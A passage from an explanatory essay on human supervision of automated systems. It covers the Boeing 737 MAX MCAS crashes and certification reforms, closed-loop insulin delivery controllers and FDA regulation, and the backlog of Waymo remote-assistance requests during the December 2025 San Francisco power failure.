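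The crew then extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off for more than two minutes, and later retracted them without any recorded discussion. Between 06:25:27 and 06:30:38, MCAS activated 21 times, or about once every 15 seconds. The captain countered every activation and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. Meanwhile, air traffic control gave the crew a series of new headings, and the first officer read through a checklist written for an aircraft that was steady and in trim.

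At 06:30:48, the captain asked the first officer to take over, without explaining that he had been trimming continually. The flight recorder shows what happened to the stabiliser from that point, starting at 5.4 on the trim scale:

| Local time | What moved the stabiliser | Trim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 3.4 |
| 06:31:08 | First officer, 1 second | 3.5 |
| 06:31:15 | MCAS, about 3 seconds, then first officer, 1 second | 2.9 |
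| 06:31:19 | First officer, 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 06:31:27 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 06:31:36 | First officer, 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 06:31:43 | MCAS, 4 seconds | 0.3 |

In less than 50 seconds, MCAS trimmed the nose down by about 5.7 degrees, and the first officer reversed about 0.6 degrees of that. He pulled on the column with increasing force, up to 103 pounds, before the recording ended at 06:31:54. Under the rules, controlling an aircraft should never take more than 75 pounds.

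### Ethiopian 302

The Ethiopian crew had information that the Lion Air crews lacked. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The change described how a false sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down trim and required pilots to set the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

Shortly after takeoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. The stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts followed. After the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, which the captain only partly corrected. MCAS then activated again, and he reversed that second movement but not the rest of the first. The crew discussed the cutout switches and used them, much as Boeing had expected, though not within seconds.

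The aircraft was still out of trim when the crew turned the electric trim motor off, so they had to keep pulling hard on the column. The first officer tried the hand wheel and reported that it did not work. The engines were still near takeoff power, and the high speed put a heavy load on the stabiliser, which made the wheel very hard to turn. About 32 seconds before impact, two short electric trim movements appear in the flight data, which suggests that the crew had turned the motor back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived.

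The two accidents exposed different gaps in Boeing's reasoning. The Lion Air crew never identified a runaway stabiliser, perhaps because the movement kept stopping and starting, while a typical runaway is continuous. The Ethiopian crew identified the problem, but they turned off the motor before they had restored the trim, and trimming by hand then required more strength than they had. The NTSB concluded that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from Boeing's assumptions.

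### How reliable the pilots had to be

The 737 MAX was certified on the mistaken assumption that pilots would respond dependably to a failure, though their response had not been tested. The analysis included the probability of equipment failures but, as the KNKT notes, left out human error, even though the pilots were the protection against the failure. Boeing left the pilots the task of stopping MCAS, which fits the pattern Bainbridge had described, but did not tell them about the system.

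A rough calculation shows what that omission hid. Boeing counted 25 stick-shaker activations during or soon after takeoff on 737s over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, most of them caused by faulty angle-of-attack readings. Because MCAS used one of the two sensors on each flight, about half of such faults would have reached it:

$$\frac{25}{240{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx \frac{1}{19{,}000{,}000}\ \text{per flight hour}$$

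For this failure to cause no more than one crash per billion flight hours, crews would have had to save the aircraft about 51 times out of 52. Three crews are known to have faced the failure, and two of them lost the aircraft. At that success rate, the chance of two or more losses in three cases is about 1 in 900. Other crews may have handled the failure without reporting it, but there would have to be dozens of them to support the assumption that crews would succeed that often.

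Boeing's test pilots could not have measured that success rate in a few simulator sessions. They could have learned much more by starting with a failed sensor and testing ordinary airline crews who had not been told what to expect.

### The case against the crews and the mechanics

Many pilots and commentators have put much of the blame on training and maintenance, and the KNKT report supports this view with plenty of evidence. The first officer of Lion Air 610 did not know the steps he was supposed to have memorised, and his training records showed earlier trouble handling the aircraft and finding the right checklist. The captain shared little information and did not declare an emergency, so the controller did not give the flight priority.

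The maintenance failures came earlier. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had probably calibrated the sensor wrongly. The mechanic who fitted it provided photographs of a successful test, but they showed a different aircraft. In a later trial, the same type of test detected a sensor with a large error. The crew that survived the failure did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew had no warning of either. Better work at any of these points might have prevented the crash.

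Investigators disagreed more sharply over Ethiopian 302. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gave the probable cause as MCAS alone, acting on a false sensor reading. As Flightradar24 describes, American and French investigators took the very unusual step of publishing separate comments. The NTSB (2022) agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures properly. In further objections published the following month, the NTSB (2023) said it believed that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane, whereas the Ethiopian report blamed an electrical fault.

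The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, gives less weight to criticism of the pilots. Both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. The Lion Air first officer had more than 4,200, but the Ethiopian Airlines first officer had only 207. The committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

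The crews made mistakes, but those mistakes do little to defend the certification. An airliner has to be safe with average pilots, imperfect mechanics and the occasional bird strike, because its designers can foresee all of these. The two flights had different airlines, crews and sensor faults, but on both, MCAS responded to the fault by putting the aircraft into a dive. Criticism of the crews is stronger as an argument about preventing future accidents, because even a redesigned aircraft will have failures that only a well-trained crew can handle.

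### The redesign and the new rules

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. In its response to the Indonesian report, Boeing (2019) described three changes. MCAS now compares both sensors and acts only if they agree. It activates once instead of repeatedly, and a pilot can always counteract it with the control column.

The FAA made the new software mandatory in November 2020. If the two sensors' readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees, the software turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight. The differences on the two accident flights were about 21 and 59 degrees. The software cannot determine from two readings which one is wrong, so the aircraft flies without MCAS. It is then slightly harder to handle near a stall but otherwise flies normally. The FAA also required a working sensor-disagreement alert and simulator training that included MCAS.

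These changes fix one function. The NTSB had also asked the FAA for changes covering all airliners, not just the MAX. Whenever manufacturers assume that pilots will respond promptly to a failure, they would have to consider every alert that could accompany it. The NTSB also wanted validated methods for testing such assumptions, and cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first. An international review for the FAA (JATR, 2019) went further and favoured removing hazards through design, relying on pilots as little as possible.

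The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. It also directs the FAA to require manufacturers to assess the safety of significant design changes using realistic pilot response times, and to update those assessments when the design changes again. Under such a rule, Boeing would have had to formally reconsider its analysis when it raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

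In August 2024, the FAA issued a broad revision of its safety assessment standards for airliners, with new guidance to replace a circular from 1988. The revision mainly tightens the treatment of combined failures and of faults that can stay hidden until something else breaks. Manufacturers may still count on pilots to respond correctly if they show that the crew can recognise the failure and that the required actions are reasonable. The FAA asks for better support for this assumption, but it does not require manufacturers to measure how likely pilots are to fail to respond correctly.

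Congress made a separate compromise on alarms. The 2020 law barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern alerting system, which the 737 lacks. Boeing had not finished certifying two further versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, by then, and Congress exempted them. In return, it required an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stick-shaker warning. Airlines have three years from the MAX 10's certification to add both to the MAX aircraft they already fly.

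## Automated insulin delivery, where the patient is the supervisor

An automated insulin system relies on supervision by a patient, or a patient's parent, who has had a short training course and may be asleep when something goes wrong. Airline pilots, by contrast, can train in a simulator for failures that most of them will never meet. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lets the body's cells take up glucose from the blood. Without it, glucose rises, and within hours the blood can become dangerously acidic (ketoacidosis). Too much insulin causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to confusion, seizures and unconsciousness. A patient supervising the system may therefore be least able to think clearly just after it has given too much insulin.

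### A pump that can only add insulin

A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates an insulin dose, and a pump delivers it through a thin tube. The pump gives basal insulin, a small, steady supply for the body's needs between meals, and boluses, which are larger single doses for a meal or a high reading.

The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags several minutes behind the blood. Insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours. The controller on the water tank could close its valve again after opening it too far, but a pump cannot take insulin back. If it has given too much, it can only stop, and the patient has to eat sugar.

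Suspending insulin delivery often comes too late to prevent hypoglycaemia. In its clearance summary for Medtronic's SmartGuard technology, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) describes a test of a feature that suspends the pump when it predicts low glucose. Researchers gave 69 people extra insulin to lower their glucose. The pump suspended delivery, but 27 participants still became hypoglycaemic.

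Meals are the hardest disturbance to control, because carbohydrates can raise glucose faster than insulin can lower it. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of algorithms that handle unannounced meals. The algorithms typically detected a meal 25 to 40 minutes after it began, and the insulin then needed time to work. The median algorithm detected 88% of meals, and 93% of its detections were real. At three meals a day, it would miss about 130 meals a year and falsely detect about 70, each of which could trigger a dose of insulin with no food to match it.

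Most systems therefore rely on the user to announce meals, usually by entering the grams of carbohydrate and confirming a bolus. This arrangement is called a hybrid closed loop. The system adjusts basal insulin and corrects high glucose by itself, which is roughly level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but it delivers a meal bolus only after the user approves it.

### A correction that would overshoot

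Suppose one unit of insulin eventually lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL. The target is 120 mg/dL and the sensor reads 220 at noon, so the right correction is 100/50, or 2 units. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that insulin acts evenly over four hours and the patient eats nothing.

By one o'clock, a quarter of the dose has acted and glucose has fallen to 195. The other 1.5 units are still active and will lower it by another 75, to the target. A controller that ignored them would calculate a new correction of 75/50, or 1.5 units. The patient would have received 3.5 units in total, enough to bring glucose down to 45 mg/dL, and doctors consider anything below 54 serious.

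Controllers avoid this by subtracting the insulin that has yet to act, known as insulin on board:

$$\text{dose} = \frac{G - G_{\text{target}}}{S} - \text{insulin on board} = \frac{195 - 120}{50} - 1.5 = 0$$

Here $G$ is the current glucose and $S$ is the fall that one unit produces. The result depends on the controller's setting for how long insulin stays active. If someone set this time to two hours instead of four, the controller would count only 1 unit on board at one o'clock and give another 0.5. Glucose would end at 95 instead of 120, which is harmless here, but a walk after lunch would be more likely to push it too low.

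### SmartGuard and Control-IQ

Medtronic built SmartGuard, the controller in its MiniMed 780G pump, on PID control. After a meal, the integral term of an ordinary PID controller would keep adding insulin long after the patient had received enough. Medtronic's design subtracts an allowance for the insulin already in the body:

$$u(t) = u_{\text{PID}}(t) - \gamma\, I(t)$$

In this formula, $u$ is the infusion rate, $I$ is the estimated insulin level and $\gamma$ sets how strongly $I$ reduces $u$, an effect engineers call insulin feedback. Another part of the software adds correction boluses.

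Tandem's Control-IQ belongs to the MPC family. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes its method as "treat to range". It forecasts glucose half an hour ahead and leaves the patient's programmed basal rate alone if the forecast falls within a target range. If the forecast is too high, it gives more insulin, and if it is too low, it gives less or none. The FDA's summary compares the two systems:

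| | SmartGuard | Control-IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal target (mg/dL) | 100, 110 or 120 | 112.5 to 160 |
| Higher temporary target, for example for exercise | 150 | 140 to 160 |
| Basal adjustment | Every 5 minutes | Every 5 minutes |
| Automatic correction boluses | Calculated every 5 minutes | At most one an hour |
| Time a dose counts as active | 2 to 8 hours, adjustable | 5 hours |

The hourly limit in Control-IQ gives each correction some time to show its effect before the next. In sleep mode, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems*, Control-IQ narrows its range to 112.5–120 mg/dL and adjusts only basal insulin, giving no correction boluses. Both systems can also drop to a limited basal rate, or leave automatic mode, when conditions require it.

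In Medtronic's simulations with virtual patients, these settings affected both time in range and time with low glucose. Time in range, the usual measure of success, is the share of the day that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. With a target of 100 mg/dL and an active insulin time of two hours, it averaged 81.8%, and patients spent 2.3% of the day below 70. With a target of 120 and four hours, the figures were 76% and 1%. The lower target and shorter active time gave patients 84 more minutes a day in range, but also 19 more minutes below 70. Because both settings changed together, the comparison does not separate their effects.

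These systems also track their targets less closely than control systems usually track a setpoint. In Medtronic's US study, adults who set a target of 100 mg/dL averaged 141. Meals raise glucose faster than the controller can safely lower it.

### What the randomised trials found

The main trial of Control-IQ, published in 2019, randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 and over to the system or to a pump and sensor without automatic dosing, and nobody dropped out. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that after six months, time in range had risen from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the control group. The rise with Control-IQ is equivalent to 2.4 more hours in range a day. Time below 70 mg/dL fell from 3.6% to 1.6% with Control-IQ and from 2.9% to 2.3% in the control group. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, improved by 0.3 percentage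 points with Control-IQ and did not improve in the control group.

Later trials support the main result. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials and found a gain of almost 12 percentage points in time in range, but no clear reduction in low glucose during the day, when people eat and exercise.

The iLet bionic pancreas requires less input from its users. They enter only their body weight to set it up, and they describe each meal as usual, larger or smaller than usual instead of counting carbohydrates. *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch congress report, describes a 2022 trial that randomly assigned 440 people, 165 of them children and teenagers, to usual care or to the iLet with one of two kinds of insulin. After 13 weeks, HbA1c had fallen by about half a percentage point with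 the iLet relative to usual care. Among adults, 43% of those using the iLet with standard insulin improved by at least that much, compared with 17% of those in usual care.

At the start of the trial, 31% of the participants already used a hybrid closed-loop system, so usual care was a fairly demanding comparison. Usual care was also a mixture of treatments, so the trial cannot show whether the iLet controls glucose better than Control-IQ does. It does show that people can give a controller much rougher information about their meals and still improve their glucose control.

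### Trials without meal announcements

Patients and their relatives wrote OpenAPS, an open-source dosing algorithm, years before companies sold automated systems. Some users gradually stopped telling the system about meals. In *Fully closed-loop systems* (2026), Lal, Braune and colleagues, one of whom works on the algorithm, wrote that OpenAPS was still the only real-world option for this. Companies were testing their own versions, but none had regulatory clearance for use without meal announcements.

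The CLOSE-IT trial tested OpenAPS on Android phones in adults. After 12 weeks of announcing meals, participants were randomly assigned to continue or stop for another 12. Those who stopped spent 66% of the time with their glucose in range, compared with 69% for those who continued. After adjustment, the difference was 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 1.7. This met the trial's criterion for stopping to be considered no worse than continuing, but the interval includes a loss of about an hour and a half in range per day. These preliminary results were presented at a 2025 conference. The trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets, whose meals would have been easier for the system to handle.

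In a smaller trial, Pancreas4ALL, 16 adolescents at a camp spent three-day periods entering exact carbohydrate amounts, describing meals roughly, or not announcing meals at all. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three conditions. Three supervised days at a camp are not enough to show what happens at school or during an illness.

MiniMed's new Vivera algorithm lost more when its users stopped announcing meals. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports on its first trial in people, in which 24 adults spent three weeks with each approach:

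| Meal announcements | Time in range |
|---|---|
| Every meal | 82.3% |
| None | 73.8% |
| When the user chose | 76.7% |

When participants skipped every announcement, they spent about two hours less per day in range. The share of time below 54 mg/dL stayed at 0.2% to 0.3%, so most of the lost time went to high glucose, which harms people over years, and not to dangerous lows. The phases ran one after another without randomisation, and the participants already had well-controlled diabetes. People who often forget their meal boluses may have more to gain, but this trial included few of them.

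In October 2026, a group led by Brynn Marks of the charity Breakthrough T1D proposed a definition of a fully closed loop. According to Isaacs (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*, such a system must work without requiring users to announce meals or activity, and must limit time with glucose below 54 mg/dL to under 1%. Its class then depends on the time spent in a tighter range, 70 to 140 mg/dL, with more than 50% required for class 3, more than 70% for class 2 and more than 90% for class 1. In Medtronic's US study of SmartGuard, adults spent 56.1% of the time in this range and children 49.2%, both well below the class 2 threshold even though they announced their meals.

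### What is left for the patient

With a hybrid system, users no longer have to adjust basal insulin through the day or work out every correction, and the system keeps dosing while they sleep. They still handle meals, exercise, illness and faulty equipment. Lal and colleagues describe how this list would shrink. A system without meal announcements relieves users only of handling meals, and even a fully closed loop leaves them to deal with equipment failures.

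The infusion set, the tube and its soft tip under the skin, can kink, leak or come out. Glucose then rises and the controller orders more insulin, which does not reach the body. The controller still counts those units as delivered, so it overestimates how much insulin is active in the body. From the glucose reading alone, the problem looks much like the aftermath of a large meal. A user who suspects the set has to replace it and may need to inject insulin by hand. Waiting is dangerous because the pump provides no long-acting insulin as a reserve. In *Real‐World Experience With Control‐IQ Technology in Saudi Children With Insulin‐Dependent Diabetes*, 3% of the children had mild to moderate ketoacidosis related to technical problems within six months, though none had severe hypoglycaemia.

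When the sensor stops sending readings, the fallback is partly automatic. According to Innolitics, which republishes FDA device summaries, the Omnipod 5 system enters a limited mode after 20 minutes without readings. The pump then gives no more than the preprogrammed basal rate. This protects against an overdose based on old data, but high glucose goes uncorrected unless the user checks for it and acts.

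Exercise is difficult to manage because muscles take up glucose while earlier insulin is still working. Users have to choose a higher target beforehand, since raising it halfway through a run doesn't remove the insulin already in the body. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* calls unannounced activity a key limitation of hybrid systems and suggests testing heart-rate and movement sensors. Marks's group requires a 30-minute exercise test only for its highest class, 1a. HCPLive's *Why Exercise Testing Matters for Fully Closed-Loop Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) describes that requirement as somewhat aspirational and notes that fear of hypoglycaemia keeps many people from exercising.

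### Burden, trust and practice

People who get an automated system mostly keep it running. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) found that the median user spent 94.2% of the year in automatic mode, with no significant decline. The sample of 9,451 people included only those who had uploaded data for more than 12 months, so it excluded anyone who gave up early.

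Some direct evidence also suggests that automation reduces patients' work. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a crossover trial of a fully closed loop in 26 adults on dialysis. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time, compared with 37.7% on their usual insulin, and most participants said they spent less time managing their diabetes. The one episode of severe hypoglycaemia during the closed-loop period happened while the algorithm was not running.

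A system that reduces users' work does not always reduce their worry. Some commercial systems require extra fingerstick tests or return the user to manual mode when glucose stays high. Lal and colleagues point out that this happens more to people who enter few meals, so the people who most need relief from the work may be interrupted most. Marks's group wants trials to measure diabetes distress and quality of life alongside glucose. The Vivera trial has not yet shown how burdensome users found each approach.

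Users can trust the controller too little or too much. A user who distrusts it may add a manual bolus when glucose is slow to fall, which recreates the overshoot that tracking insulin on board was meant to prevent. A user who trusts it completely may wait for it to fix a blocked infusion set. Some designs give impatient users a safer way to intervene. CamAPS HX, an MPC system that researchers tested in 24 adolescents without meal announcements, has optional "Boost" and "Ease Off" functions. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* explains that these functions make the algorithm's dosing more or less intense, so the algorithm remains in control.

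Bainbridge's concern about lost skill is plausible here, but little direct evidence supports it. The trials measured glucose while the systems worked, not how well people would dose by hand after a year of automation. Users of hybrid systems still practise estimating carbohydrates several times a day. A fully closed loop would remove that practice too, and a child who starts on one soon after diagnosis may never learn the skill. That child would still need to know what to do if the pump failed on a school trip. Isaacs expects education to continue but shift toward such tasks, including recognising a failed infusion site.

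### An app that emptied the battery

In 2024, Tandem recalled version 2.7 of its iPhone app for the t:slim X2, the pump that runs Control-IQ. A software fault made the app crash and restart repeatedly. The restarts increased Bluetooth communication with the pump and drained its battery, so the pump could shut down much sooner than its user expected and stop delivering insulin. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class. By mid-April it had reports of 224 injuries and no deaths.

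The failure came from the app, an accessory that many users probably saw as a convenient display, and not from the dosing algorithm. It affected the patient through a shared battery. The pump sounds an alarm when its power is low, but a sleeping user can miss it. Tandem issued a corrected version of the app. The case shows why testing the controller alone is not enough, which the FDA's rules already took into account.

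### The FDA's rules for controllers and their connections

New types of medical device start in the FDA's strictest class, which requires full premarket approval. In July 2019, Tandem asked the agency to place Control-IQ in a lower class, and the FDA agreed that December. *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (FDA, 2022) added the decision to the agency's regulations. Manufacturers can now bring later controllers to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. SmartGuard reached the market this way, by comparison with Control-IQ. "Interoperable" means that the sensor, controller and pump can come from different companies.

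In exchange, manufacturers have to meet special controls. The most important for supervision are:

- clinical data from the intended users in realistic situations;
- a study showing that an intended user can operate the device safely;
- proof that treatment stays safe when devices lose contact and reconnect;
- sensors and pumps that meet the FDA's standards for connected devices;
- a record of commands, malfunctions, alarms and the user's acknowledgements;
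- a training plan, and an agreement on which manufacturer investigates complaints.

The last two help when it is unclear which product failed. If a patient has a severe low in blood sugar, the record can show whether the sensor sent a false reading, the controller calculated the wrong dose or the pump failed to deliver the dose as instructed. Without an agreement, each company could blame the other two.

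FDA's broader guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), is not binding and covers ventilators and anaesthesia machines as well as insulin pumps. It names complacency, loss of situational awareness and skill degradation as hazards that manufacturers should consider. It recommends limits on the total dose that include the drug "the body has not yet responded to", a general description of insulin on board. It also warns that a controller can hide a patient's deterioration by compensating for it, as the tank controller hid a leak, and recommends telling the user when delivery has been at its maximum for unexpectedly long.

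If a fallback needs a person to respond, the FDA says the manufacturer should consider that person's reaction time and training, and verify that users can perform the task. Boeing's analysis of MCAS lacked this. The agency also recommends collecting data during clinical studies on how users respond to faults, because some errors appear only in real use. Such data will still be sparse for rare faults, and participants may respond differently because they know they are being watched.

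### Approving changes in advance

A software change that could significantly affect safety normally requires a new submission to the FDA, but US law lets the agency approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes each change, the tests it must pass and its likely effects. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can release the change without another submission. A departure from the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness still requires a new submission.

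The FDA approved such a plan for SmartGuard in August 2025 and cleared an updated version in July 2026. Its summary of the updated version describes changes that would let SmartGuard work with future connected devices, but no new dosing rules (FDA, 2026).

Dosing rules would be harder to approve this way. Some systems now in late-stage trials use neural networks, and Isaacs reports that it is uncertain how quickly they adapt when a person's activity changes from day to day. Under the 2023 guidance, manufacturers should describe such a model and the patients whose data trained it, and discuss machine learning with the agency to get specific advice. A company could test a new dosing rule on thousands of virtual patients under a plan agreed in advance, but those tests will not show how people's behaviour changes if the rule works well enough that they stop announcing meals.

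## Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power failure

At Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, about 70 people on duty at any one time answer requests for help from a fleet of about 3,000 driverless cars. That is enough when few cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco led to far more requests than the staff could answer promptly. Cars waited at intersections where the traffic lights were out, and some stopped cars got in the way of an ambulance and fire crews.

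### The car drives and the staff advise

The car's software steers, brakes and decides when to go. When the right action is unclear, it sends a request to a remote assistance agent, who answers a question or suggests an action. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), agents do not watch any car continuously, and the software can reject their advice. Agents do not drive the cars, although Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that some US staff can make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph to clear a traffic lane, but had done this only in training.

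This is an unusual form of supervisory control because the software determines when a person gets involved. One agent can therefore serve dozens of cars, but an agent who is not watching cannot correct a mistake unless the software first detects a problem.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. In some cases the car also requests confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer. That crossing is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because it needs a person's approval, unlike most of the car's other driving.

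### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

Two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger service, give the best record of the day. Waymo (2026) wrote one. The other is the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency (SFMTA) also filed for the city's fire, police and emergency departments. Together they give this sequence:

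| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:18 pm | Firefighters set out for a burning electrical substation, where they have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power, and the city's 911 dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
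| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest share of its reports about stalled cars |

The cars handled most dark signals without trouble. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the blackout area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and other accounts wrongly reported these stops as 1,500 separate cars. Some stops were due to ordinary congestion, and over 96% of all the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks had to collect 62 cars.

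Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, crossings would have outnumbered stops by more than four to one. But each stopped car could still delay an ambulance. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and were on the line for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

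The city counted 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA expects that many incidents went unrecorded because staff were busy. It also acknowledges that nobody can cleanly separate the harm done by stalled cars from that done by the blackout. Calls to 911 rose by about 40% that day, and most were unrelated to driverless cars.

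The filings differ on when the trouble began. Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first hours, but firefighters at the substation had to move a Waymo car soon after 2:18 pm, and dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 pm. Waymo suspended service almost three hours later. Its incident response manager, Sam Cooper, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company's protocol was to get riders to their destinations, so it did not cancel trips at once. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the utility's estimates of when power would return were also too optimistic.

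Waymo's hotline had been slow before the power failure. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting an effective response until the mayor sent a text message. Futurism's *Beta Tested* reports that the city transit control centre's calls to Waymo about stalled cars have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024.

### Why the answers came late

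Several experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, raised two other possibilities. The cars might have rejected every suggestion from the agents, or Waymo might have lacked a good way to sort and queue requests when there were too many. Three days after the blackout, Waymo said the cause was a backlog of requests.

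Waymo has not said how large the backlog was. It and six other companies refused to tell a US senator how often their staff help the cars, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. An invented example can still show how such a backlog forms. Suppose 60 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 120 a minute. If 200 requests a minute arrive, the backlog $B$ after $t$ minutes and the wait $W$ for a new request are

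$$B(t) = (200 - 120)\,t = 80t, \qquad W(t) = \frac{B(t)}{120}$$

In the third minute, the wait for a new request passes two minutes. From then on, every car that sends a request stops long enough to count in the CPUC's statistics, although no car has malfunctioned and every agent is working at full speed. After ten minutes, 800 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait nearly seven minutes.

Adding staff after a queue has formed clears it only slowly. If 60 more agents start work at the ten-minute mark, the team can answer 240 requests a minute. The backlog then shrinks by 40 a minute and takes another 20 minutes to clear.

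The same 60 agents would seem sufficient on a normal day. Suppose the city has 1,000 cars, and each independently sends a request every 25 minutes on average. That makes 40 requests a minute, a third of what the agents can handle. Random variation would usually move the number up or down by about six, and it would practically never reach 120. In a blackout, however, all the cars meet dark signals at the same time. If each now sends a request every five minutes, the total is 200 a minute. These requests are correlated because they have a common cause, so planners could not use years of records from normal days to work out how many agents a blackout requires.

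At the hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the company analyses demand in detail and can add agents as demand rises. The company evidently did not add them fast enough in December, when one event affected much of the fleet and staffing that suited average demand was not enough.

The example also leaves out that delays in a real queue can create more delays. Smith noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an agent clears a car that is stuck behind another Waymo, it still can't move until someone clears the car in front. According to the county transportation authority's summary of the hearing (SFCTA, 2026), Waymo has since created a kind of triage system to decide which problems to handle first. According to the same summary, the surge in requests also slowed answers on the emergency hotline. The blackout therefore overloaded both the normal way of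 getting a car moving and the backup.

### Fewer requests, or less oversight?

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of confirmation requests from its cars. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which lets cars there cross dark signals with fewer requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was new. Operators of Google's data centres had similarly asked for fewer manual steps after seeing the AI's recommendations.

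The confirmations had arguably become a needless check. The cars were already programmed with the rule for dark signals, and a car that waits in an intersection for seven minutes is itself a danger. Agents also make mistakes, so their approval can make a maneuver look safer without reducing the risk. Markey's office cites a case from a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave it wrong information.

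Whether the change weakens oversight depends on how often agents used to refuse a confirmation, which Waymo has not released. If they rightly refused one in 1,000, and all 7,000 crossings had needed a confirmation, dropping it would have sent seven cars into an intersection when they should have waited. At one in a million, the check would have prevented almost no mistakes and caused a lot of waiting. Waymo could settle much of the argument by publishing the refusals and a review of how many were correct.

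Every car in the region uses the same blackout marking, so an error in it could cause many cars to make the same mistake together. The marking also covers only one kind of surge in requests. In an earthquake, cars might send requests about rubble, crowds or police officers directing traffic by hand, and knowing that the power is out would not resolve them. The alert could in principle be used more generally, because a sudden rise in requests of any kind would be a reason to call in staff or stop accepting rides, but Waymo has described it only for dark signals.

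### Three experts on what went wrong

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thinks Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. The queue example supports this view, since a backlog is easiest to prevent in its first few minutes. He also wants Waymo to hold mock disaster drills with city officials, and regulators to demand proof that the company could cope with an earthquake.

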